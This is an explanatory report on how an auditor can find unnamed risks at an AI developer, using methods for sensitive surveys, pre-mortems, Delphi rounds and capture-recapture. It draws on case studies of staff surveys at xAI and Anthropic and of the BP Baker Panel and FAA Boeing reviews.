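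Anonymity seems to matter to people in the industry. Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI identified 16 cases in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If a company's staff are raising concerns with reporters but report none in its own survey, the auditor should doubt the survey results.

### Randomised response

Some staff will not trust any survey host. Randomised response protects them even if a manager sees their answer, because chance decides some of the answers. The economist Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965, and the version below is a later variant.

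Suppose 200 Tarnwell employees respond to the statement "In the past year I kept quiet about a serious risk because I feared the consequences." Each rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes, and anyone who rolls a 6 says no, whatever the truth is. Everyone else answers truthfully. If p is the true share of people who kept quiet:

share who say yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × p

p = (share who say yes − 1/6) / (2/3)

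If 60 people (30%) say yes, then p is 0.133 / 0.667, or 20%. The die produces about 33 of the 60 yes answers. The other 27 come from the roughly 133 people who answered truthfully, and 27 is about 20% of 133.

A manager who saw one employee's yes could not tell whether it was true. The protection is only partial, because with these figures about 56% of the people who say yes did keep quiet, compared with 20% of all staff. If the die forced more of the answers, employees would be better protected but the auditor would learn less.

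The price is precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is:

√(share who say yes × share who say no / number of respondents) / (2/3)

With 200 respondents, the randomised response estimate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) / 0.667, or about 4.9 percentage points. If the true rate were the same and everyone answered honestly, a direct question would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 points. Randomised response would need about 590 respondents to match that.

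But a direct question can give a precise estimate that is wrong. If 20% of staff kept quiet and half of them deny it, the direct estimate will be close to 10% however many people answer. With 200 respondents and the same true rate, randomised response has a smaller typical error than a direct question once denial lowers the direct estimate by more than about four percentage points.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. Some staff dislike saying yes to something they did not do, even when the roll requires it. If one person in ten always says no, the share of yes answers falls from 30% to 27% and the estimate drops to 15.5%. Staff should use a real die, because whoever runs an online one could record the rolls.

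The method is close to useless for small groups. Even if all 40 of Tarnwell's safety staff answered, the die rolls alone would give the estimate a standard error of about nine percentage points.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's sensitive answer in a total. The auditor splits staff at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and the other sees the same four plus one about keeping quiet. Everyone says how many statements are true, but not which. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, the difference of 0.2 suggests that 20% of staff kept quiet.

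Nobody has to roll a die or say something untrue, but the estimate is even less precise. The table compares the three methods for 200 honest respondents and a true rate of 20%, assuming that respondents' totals in the list experiment have a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.8 points | 14% to 26% |
| Randomised response | 4.9 points | 10% to 30% |
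| List experiment, 100 people in each group | 14 points | 0% to 48% |

The harmless statements also need care. Someone for whom all five are true has to answer "five", which gives the secret away.

### Whether these methods work

Both methods seem to reduce false answers without eliminating them. In the six studies that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed, randomised response cut the share of false answers from 49% to 38%.

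Mississippi's 2011 vote on an anti-abortion amendment to its constitution provided another test, because some people who had voted against it were reluctant to say so. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked voters how they had voted and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions clearly underestimated the vote against the amendment. A list experiment came much closer, and randomised response came closest.

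Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combined the available list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that fear of other people's reactions usually shifted answers by less than ten percentage points, and on some subjects hardly at all. A list experiment with a few hundred respondents is too small to detect such a shift. Employees who own shares and work for the people they would be criticising may have more reason to hide their views than the average survey respondent, but the evidence does not show how much more.

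An auditor would probably learn most by asking half of the staff directly and giving the other half the die. Suppose 350 people in each half answer, and 5% of the direct half say they kept quiet, while the randomised half gives an estimate of 20%. The 15-point gap has a standard error of just under four points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It would show that many people at Tarnwell won't admit to keeping quiet even in an anonymous survey, and the auditor should then be suspicious of the staff's other favourable answers.

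### When nobody knows

If both halves report almost nothing, staff may have failed to notice the danger rather than chosen to hide it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set of scans. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

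The radiologists who missed the gorilla had no reason to conceal it. They were looking carefully for something else, and in an anonymous survey they would have honestly said that the scans held nothing odd. All 25 untrained people who took the same test missed it too, so an outsider who gets the same instructions as the staff may well overlook the same things.

Everyone at Tarnwell might assume that a model can reveal only what it learned in training. The company's tests, register and launch reviews would then all rely on that assumption. If Tarnwell released a model that could learn dangerous biology from a user's documents, every employee could truthfully say that day that they knew of no missing risk. Morrison and Milliken suggest that top managers who have worked together for a long time hold their shared assumptions more deeply and question them less. The auditor can check how long Tarnwell's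 leaders have worked together and how many of its safety staff trained in the same few places, though neither fact proves a blind spot.

After an outsider has found a missing risk, an auditor can more easily tell whether staff had failed to see it or had seen it and kept quiet. The auditor can ask staff in private whether they had thought of it before, and ask those who say yes for a dated note or message, because many people will believe afterwards that they saw it coming. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue said that colleagues also knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it. If Tarnwell's staff can produce old messages about the risk, the company needs to find out why nobody passed them on. If they have none, the risk may have been new to everyone, and Tarnwell needs people who start from different assumptions.

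## Asking staff which risks they see and checking the answers against the register

An auditor can use attitude questions to learn whether staff feel able to talk about danger, but not which dangers they have in mind. To find that out, the auditor has to ask staff to name risks and compare their answers with the firm's risk register. If several employees independently describe a serious risk that is missing from the register, the auditor has direct evidence of a gap in how the firm identifies risks.

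### Open questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of options. In 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed that a list can strongly steer people's answers. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When the question was open, about 2% gave one of four uncommon answers, such as the quality of public schools. They showed another group those four answers and invited them to name something else if they preferred, and 60% picked one of the four. If Tarnwell's auditor offered a list of known risks and a box marked "other", most staff would probably choose from the list.

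A better question would be "What are the most serious ways our models could cause harm in the next two years?" For each answer, the auditor should ask what would cause the harm, what would happen and who would suffer. Without those details, the auditor cannot tell whether two people are describing the same risk. The question should come before any closed questions about risk, because those might suggest answers. It should also say that guesses are welcome, since some employees think they need solid data before they speak.

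Writing takes effort, so many people will leave the box empty, and the auditor should not treat an empty box as a sign that someone sees no risks.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has heard them all. At Tarnwell, the leader might say, "It is a year from now, and our new model has caused a serious accident. What happened?"

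Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they did not test whether people's reasons were correct, so the paper does not support his claim. They asked people to explain events, some set in the past and others in the future, and described some as certain and others as possible. Whether an event was past or future made little difference. When the outcome was certain, people gave longer explanations with a higher proportion of specific happenings. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose, not how long they spent on it.

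The experiment still supports telling staff that the accident *has* happened instead of asking them what might go wrong, because specific explanations are easier to check against a register. In a later experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including listing pros and cons. That could help an overconfident team, but it does not show that the problems people thought of were real.

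Having staff write their answers alone first is probably one of the most valuable parts of the method. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found in 1987 that people who worked separately and then pooled their ideas produced more ideas than groups of the same size who talked together, mainly because people in a group had to wait their turn to speak. Writing separately also stops a senior person from setting the direction before anyone else has answered.

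### Delphi rounds and prediction markets

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert judgements without a meeting. Participants answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and they answer again. A firm could use the first round to ask participants an open question about which risks they see. In the second, participants would rate the likelihood and severity of each risk on a merged list of their answers, and in the third they could change their ratings after reading one another's reasons.

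In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups made more accurate judgements than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate ones in two, and tied in two. Compared with groups that talked face to face, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. But these studies measured the accuracy of people's estimates, not whether they found risks that others had missed.

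The later rounds may even lower the rating of an unusual risk. If one engineer has seen a model do something alarming and 19 colleagues have not, the group's typical rating will be low, and the engineer may lower their own rating to match. The auditor should keep every risk from the first round and look closely at any whose ratings vary widely.

In an internal prediction market, employees trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 15 cents, the traders as a group put the probability at about 15%. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets forecast better than the companies' experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower, but prices at Google were too optimistic.

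A prediction market can reveal bad news that staff aren't passing to their managers. In 1997 Gerhard Ortner ran one at Siemens in Austria on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Traders correctly expected a delay while the official planning tools still showed that it could finish on time. But somebody has to write the question, so a market helps a firm estimate a risk it has already named. Markets also work badly for catastrophes, which are rare and could prevent the winners from being paid. Tarnwell could instead run a market on an early sign, such as whether outside testers will get a model to learn dangerous biology from an uploaded file by June.

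### Comparing the answers with the register

An auditor of a company like Tarnwell could run the comparison in six steps:

1. Take a dated copy of the register before announcing the survey, so that nobody can fill gaps in time for the audit.
2. Collect risks from staff, who answer separately and without the register in front of them.
3. Have two people independently merge answers that describe the same risk.
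4. Match the merged list to the register by source, event and consequence.
5. Ask outside specialists to rate the severity of the risks that the register lacks, without telling them how many people named each one.
6. Find out what happened to each serious one before the survey.

Suppose Tarnwell's register holds 40 risks, and the auditor merges several hundred staff answers into 30 risks, 20 of which are on the register. The specialists rate four of the other ten as serious. The records show that a manager had considered the first of these and rejected it, with written reasons. An engineer had raised the second in a ticket that nobody answered. One team had the third on its own list but never passed it on. Nobody had written down the fourth before the survey.

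The first risk may not count against the company if the manager's reasons were good. The second and third show that Tarnwell loses warnings it already has. The auditor should ask the people who named the fourth risk whether they had kept quiet about it or first thought of it when they read the question.

The 20 register entries that no employee named are also worth checking. Some may take specialist knowledge to recognise, and staff may have left out others because they trust the safeguards. But if the engineers who run a safeguard do not mention the danger it is supposed to control, the auditor should ask them what they think the safeguard is for.

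### Estimating how many risks nobody has named

The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many risks are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later catches more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

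In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied the idea to software inspections, in which several reviewers separately look for faults in the same document. The more the reviewers' findings overlap, the fewer faults they have probably missed.

For two lists, the formula is:

estimated total = risks named by staff × risks on the register / risks on both

For Tarnwell, this gives 30 × 40 / 20 = 60. Staff named 20 of the 40 risks on the register, or half, so the method assumes their 30 risks are half of all risks. The two lists together contain 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different risks, which leaves about ten that nobody has named.

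Chance alone makes this figure imprecise. The usual 95% interval for these numbers is about 50 to 70, so there could be between 0 and 20 unnamed risks. This range depends on the method's assumptions, which mostly do not hold for risk registers.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a risk on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, obvious risks tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither. Suppose Tarnwell really faces 110 risks:

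| Kind of risk | Number | On the register | Named by staff | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 19.2 |
| Obscure | 80 | 16 (20%) | 6 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 110 | 40 | 30 | 20.4 |

These are almost exactly the figures the auditor found, so the formula still gives about 60. The true number of unnamed risks would be around 60 instead of ten.

A shared blind spot has an even larger effect. If Tarnwell also faced 100 risks that nobody there could see, neither the lists nor the estimate would change. The estimate covers only risks that staff or the people who wrote the register had some chance of noticing. Those who wrote it probably share their colleagues' assumptions, and staff who have read it may repeat it. A list from outside specialists who have not seen the register would be a better second source.

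Lionel Briand and colleagues found similar problems when they evaluated capture-recapture for software inspections in 2000. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Tarnwell's two lists are like two inspectors, which is close to the worst case for the method's accuracy.

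If the auditor asks staff only for risks they think are missing from the register, the overlap will be small and the estimated total much too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. The survey should therefore ask for all serious risks, including those the company already knows about.

### How much depends on matching

An auditor who checks staff answers against the register has to decide which descriptions refer to the same risk. Suppose one employee writes "people could use the model to make a virus", another writes "long uploads get around our biology tests", and the register says "biological misuse". The auditor could count these as one risk, two or three. Software inspectors can usually agree on whether they found the same fault because they can point to the same line of code, but risks have no equivalent to a line number.

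The table shows what happens if the auditor keeps the same lists of 30 and 40 risks but matches them more or less strictly.

| Matching | On both lists | Different risks named | Estimated total | Estimated unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| Moderate | 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Loose | 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |

Switching from strict to loose matching cuts the estimated number of unnamed risks from 25 to three, without any new information about Tarnwell. Vague register entries make loose matching easy, so a company with a badly written register could get a better result than one with a precise register. Tarnwell's managers should not do the matching, and the auditor should publish the strict and loose figures together.

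Because the estimate has so many weaknesses, it is best used to decide whether to keep looking. A small overlap suggests that another round of questions would turn up more risks, but a large one is only weak evidence that few risks remain to be found. The four serious risks missing from Tarnwell's register are much better evidence than the estimate, because anyone can read them and judge whether they belong there.

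### xAI's employee survey

AI developers have published little about surveys of this kind. Their best-known staff surveys are about what AI models can do or will soon be able to do, rather than which risks staff see.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, included an employee survey in its August 2025 risk management framework (xAI, 2025). The survey would cover employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains and benchmark results. xAI listed the survey among the information it "may publish", so it did not commit to releasing any results. It kept the item in the December version (xAI, 2025).

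The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer includes it. xAI (2026) now mentions surveys only as one way to gather information about risks it has already identified, and "employee escalation" as one way to learn of incidents. The company says it uses "internal engineering expertise" to identify how its models could fail, but does not explain how it collects that expertise.

A survey of staff forecasts would have been a useful start. If many engineers expected a model to gain a certain ability within six months, xAI could have asked in advance what harm that ability might cause. The gap is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 developers and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

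### Anthropic's surveys on whether a model can do researchers' work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has surveyed staff to help judge whether a model could do its researchers' jobs. Such a model might speed up AI development, or research in other fields, enough to create severe risks. Anthropic was already reporting an "internal model use survey" in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

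The best-documented survey covered Claude Opus 4.6. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out the danger, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on answers from 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

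Eleven of the 16 participants chose the most reassuring answer, "unlikely", defined in the survey as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation, with access to some unpublished material. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

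METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes more serious criticisms. An employee who thought the outcome 40% likely had to choose the same answer as one who thought it impossible, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because a heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

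Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk. METR read summaries of those conversations and saw no reason to think the company had applied strong pressure, but pointed out that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. An auditor can reduce this problem by also following up some reassuring answers, and by publishing the first answers next to the revised ones. In a survey of only 16 people, the auditor could talk to all of them.

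METR also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 experiment with experienced software developers, participants believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Newer tools may well have changed the actual effect, but people could still misjudge it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording, report how much each person had used the model, and either add an answer such as "less than 1%" or let people give any percentage. A larger sample looks feasible because Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in a separate study of how they use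 Claude.

Anthropic's next survey was not much bigger. The company asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) introduced in April. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. For an auditor looking for new risks, that person's reasons matter more than the score of one in 18. The person may have misunderstood the question or seen the model do something the other 17 had not seen.

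By September, Anthropic was describing its evidence differently, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has no separate section for a staff survey. The company gave most weight to its experience of using the model every day before release. It also cited cases where the model fell short of skilled researchers and a test based on problems that its engineers had solved. Daily use can reveal much more than one multiple-choice question. But Anthropic does not report in the card how many people gave their views or how many disagreed, and outsiders can at least get those numbers from a published survey.

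*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that staff surveys were still part of the evidence when METR spent 11 weeks that autumn studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can check little of that evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

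The key question in the Opus 4.6 survey was about a danger Anthropic had already defined. The company could also use these surveys to look for new dangers by adding an open question, such as "What has this model done that surprised you and that none of our tests cover?" Engineers who have just spent weeks working with an unreleased model can probably answer that better than almost anyone else.

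## Interviews and observation, and two reviews that used them

In an interview, an auditor can ask for the reason behind an answer and for an example. Two accounts of the same event may contradict each other, which gives the auditor something to check. Suppose a Tarnwell engineer says her doubt about document uploads never got a reply, and her manager says he dealt with it the same week. The company's messages may show which account is right, but the auditor would not have known from a survey score to look for them. An auditor who watches a meeting can see how people treat a doubt without relying on anyone's account.

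### Choosing whom to interview

The company should not pick the interviewees, because it may pick people who are content or who speak well. The auditor can instead take the full staff list, divide it by rank and type of work, and draw names at random within each group. At Tarnwell that might mean all ten executives, 15 of the 40 safety staff and 35 of the other 950 people. A random draw also helps protect interviewees, since colleagues cannot assume that someone who is interviewed asked to complain.

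Random draws are poor at finding things that few people know. If a share q of staff know about a missing risk and the auditor interviews n of them, the chance that at least one interviewee knows is roughly:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one person in 20 knows about a risk, 35 randomly chosen interviewees have an 83% chance of including at least one who does, but the chance falls to 30% if only one in 100 knows. The auditor should therefore end each interview by asking who else to talk to, and then interview some of those people. The auditor should keep their answers separate from the random sample, which shows how common an experience is, because people recommended by colleagues may know more but are not typical.

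Former employees have less to fear from the company's managers, although exit agreements may still bind them and some still own shares. The auditor should choose them at random from everyone who left in the past two years, because volunteers probably have the strongest views. A former employee with a grudge may also be the person whose warning the company ignored, so the auditor should check the story before discounting it.

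### Asking about a specific event

"Is it easy to raise concerns here?" invites an opinion. In 1954 the American psychologist John Flanagan described the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks for one event that the person saw or took part in and goes through it step by step. At Tarnwell the questions might be:

- When did you last see a model do something that worried you?
- What exactly did it do?
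- Whom did you tell, and what did they say?
- What happened after that?
- Is any of this in writing?

Asking interviewees about the last event works better than asking about the worst, because people's worst stories are a poor guide to an ordinary month. The auditor should also ask about the last time the interviewee noticed something and decided not to mention it.

An interviewer's choice of words can change the answers. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who heard that the cars "smashed into" each other guessed 40.8 miles an hour on average, compared with 34 for those who heard "hit". Similarly, an auditor who asks how a manager "dismissed" a warning implies that the manager did dismiss it. It helps to write the opening questions in advance, and to check afterwards whether one interviewer heard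 far more complaints than another from similar staff.

### Coding the answers

After 60 interviews, an auditor has hundreds of pages of notes and can find a quotation to support almost any conclusion. Coding the notes makes such selective quotation harder. The auditor writes down categories with a rule for each, then assigns every relevant passage to one. For each doubt that staff describe, the categories might be "answered with reasons", "answered without reasons", "unanswered" and "never raised".

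Two people should code the same passages separately. Suppose they read 100 accounts of doubts that staff raised at Tarnwell and decide only whether each doubt got an answer.

| | Coder B: answered | Coder B: unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: answered | 55 | 10 |
| Coder A: unanswered | 10 | 25 |

They agree on 80 accounts, which sounds good. But each of them chose "answered" 65% of the time, so they would have agreed on 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35, or 54.5%, by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

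κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a popular scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though its inventors admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

The coders should then reread the 20 accounts on which they disagreed. One coder may count "we'll look into it" as an answer while the other does not. Once they have agreed on a rule, they can test it on accounts neither has read. A high kappa means that both coders apply the rule the same way, but the accounts themselves may still be untrue.

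### Focus groups and observed meetings

In a focus group, the auditor leads a discussion among perhaps six to eight employees. They correct one another's facts and remind one another of events, and the auditor hears which opinions people are willing to express in front of colleagues. The members should be of similar rank, because few engineers will criticise a launch review in front of the person who chaired it. If several people mention a danger in private interviews but nobody mentions it in the groups, the auditor learns that staff do not discuss it openly.

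When watching a meeting, the auditor should write down what happens just after somebody disagrees. The chair may ask for more detail, change the subject or make a joke. The auditor can then compare these notes with the official minutes. If an engineer argued at length that a test was inadequate and the minutes record only "testing discussed", the company's other minutes probably leave out doubts too.

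De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, has done this kind of work for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis it began to supervise how banks' leaders behave as well as how much capital they hold, and its specialist team includes organisational psychologists. The central bank described its approach in a 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. Supervisors read board papers, question staff and directors, and sit in on board meetings. They pay attention to matters such as:

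- who speaks, who stays silent and who interrupts
- whether the chair gives an opinion before asking for other people's
- whether directors question one another or only report to the chair
- whether anyone proposes an alternative, and how the others respond
- whether the board makes clear what it has decided and why

The supervisors then look for the cause of any pattern, first in relations within the group and then in its members' beliefs. For instance, a board might never question its finance director because the other members think it rude to comment on a colleague's field. Telling them to "challenge more" would achieve little until somebody had discussed that belief with them.

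It is hard to show that this supervision makes banks safer, because a bank that changes how its board works usually changes other things at the same time. The approach is still useful to an auditor of risk identification, since senior people often decide in a meeting whether to act on a doubt about a launch. The Dutch supervisors have legal powers over the banks, but an auditor at Tarnwell would need the contract to include the right to attend meetings.

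### The IAEA's self-assessment method

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) gives nuclear organisations a method that combines document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observations and focus groups. A team of the organisation's own staff collects the evidence, involving people at every level. The team first describes the culture as it finds it, and only then compares that description with the IAEA's idea of a strong safety culture. The order matters because a team that starts with a checklist will mostly notice what is on it.

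The IAEA wants organisations to learn from the exercise and warns against treating it as a hunt for faults, which probably makes staff more open. That openness would be hard to maintain if a company also used the results to win over a regulator, because staff would then have a reason to make the company look good. This could happen if AI developers followed the approach in Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024). *Affirmative safety* includes safety culture in the evidence that a developer could present.

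A self-assessment team may also share its colleagues' blind spots, and it lacks the independence that ISO requires of auditors. The IAEA offers its members visits by outside review teams as well. An organisation could use both kinds of team and look closely at anything that only the outsiders found.

### The Baker Panel at BP's refineries

After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board urged the company to set up an independent panel. That October, BP announced an 11-member panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The panel's task was to judge BP's safety culture and how the company oversaw safety at its five US refineries, without assigning blame for the explosion. BP paid for the work, but *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* describes the panel as thorough, independent and credible.

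The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, concentrated on fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials. It found no suitable questionnaire on these hazards, so it wrote one with 65 statements, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) responded. Its staff interviewed 360 hourly workers and contractors and 349 managers, supervisors and professionals at the refineries, as well as executives elsewhere. The panel and its staff reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents. Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries, and at Texas City the panel relied mainly on another firm's audit.

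Workers and managers at the Toledo refinery in Ohio gave very different answers. The table shows the share who disagreed with three statements, with operators at Cherry Point, in Washington state, for comparison.

| Statement | Toledo operators | Toledo operations managers | Cherry Point operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages raising process safety concerns | 30% | 7% | 1% |
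| After an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than about blame | 50% | 5% | 7% |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 52% | 24% | 14% |

The interviews helped to explain the gap. Toledo workers said that budgets prevented repairs. Managers disagreed and said that maintenance spending had risen since 2002. Many people also complained about turnover among plant managers. Toledo had had five in six years, and each seemed to bring new priorities.

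BP had a confidential telephone line, Open Talk, for raising concerns. Its records showed only two process safety concerns from the US refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers whom the panel's staff interviewed had never heard of the line, and others doubted that it was anonymous, so the low counts did not necessarily mean that there was little to report.

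In other places the survey gave too favourable a picture. Cherry Point had the best results of the five refineries, but the consultants found that it had extended the time between relief valve tests beyond the limit in its own procedure. BP's auditors had raised a similar concern in 2002. Some managers quickly rejected the consultants' conclusion, and the panel suggested that a strong safety culture might have made people there overconfident.

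At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, 84% of operators agreed that the culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns. But the consultants found a serious danger in the refinery's logs. The refinery used rupture disks, thin seals that burst under excess pressure so that a relief valve can release it. If a disk has a pinhole leak, pressure builds up on both sides and the disk bursts much too late. Every quarterly log for two years showed raised pressure behind seven of the eight disks on one tower, yet nobody had ordered the repairs that BP's procedures required. The consultants believed that staff did not understand what a small leak could do, so even workers who felt free to speak would not have reported it.

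The most important result for risk identification concerned BP's hazard analyses, formal studies in which a team works out what could go wrong in a process. Every report the consultants checked was finished on schedule, but the teams at Toledo and Whiting paid too little attention to unusual conditions such as start-up. At Carson, in California, six of the 11 studies sampled did not fully cover the chemical hazards, and one, for a unit that removed the poisonous gas hydrogen sulfide from water, did not address the gas. At three refineries the teams assumed that some safety systems would work, so they never considered the worst that could reasonably happen.

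The Baker Panel concluded that BP's system did not ensure that hazards were adequately identified, and that all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. One BP refinery manager told the panel that the refineries had "gotten to the point where they could not see risk". BP's own audits had mostly checked that the required systems existed. The panel made ten recommendations, including better audits and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years.

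BP accepted the recommendations within days, according to Process Engineering's *BP to act on damning Texas City report* (2007), and later appointed a panel member, Duane Wilson, as the monitor. Progress was uneven, and in 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a fine of $87 million, largely because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to after the explosion. The Deepwater Horizon disaster occurred in 2010 at a BP well, which was outside the panel's remit.

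In September 2022 a fire at Toledo killed two workers after flammable liquid escaped while a unit was running abnormally. The hazard analyses of 2006 had neglected that kind of situation, but the fire happened 16 years later and does not prove that the weakness remained. By early 2023 BP had sold Texas City, Carson and its share of Toledo.

### The expert panel on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety. The review also covered an arrangement under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees do some of its certification work. Boeing pays these employees, but they must act independently of the company while they do the FAA's work.

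The panel first met in March 2023 and issued its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024. Its members examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had already run. They also held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites and ranged from line workers to a board member.

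Boeing's written procedures for managing safety followed international and US frameworks, and the FAA accepted them in 2020. But interviews and union surveys showed that many employees did not know what the procedures were for. The documents were complex and kept changing, and the only explanation given for one revision of the main manual was "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

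Boeing's policy named an online system, Speak Up, as a preferred way to report concerns. Employees told the panel that they doubted the system was anonymous and would rather tell their managers. The panel could not establish that managers recorded these concerns or that anyone followed them up consistently, so a manager could hear about a new source of risk without anyone acting on it. Some managers might also have to investigate reports from their own chain of command while deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved.

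The panel found a similar mismatch when it checked a reorganisation Boeing had made to protect the employees who act for the FAA. Some of the engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's procedures still described the old structure. The new structure reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, and some employees said their managers had treated them differently after they raised concerns.

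The report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. One of the more useful findings for risk identification is that Boeing had detailed procedures for judging the safety of a change to a product, but none for deciding which business decisions could affect safety. For example, the panel reported that Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how pilots and aircraft work together, had less influence after years of reorganisation, downsizing and relocation, which were business decisions rather than changes to an aircraft.

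The panel wrote its criteria for judging interview answers only after the interviews, which would have made it easier to fit them to the answers. Like the Baker Panel, it mostly used words such as "many" and "some" instead of numbers when reporting what interviewees said, so readers cannot tell whether eight people made a complaint or 80. An auditor should publish how many interviewees made each point.

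The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the FAA's head cut this to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), published that September, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking each one.

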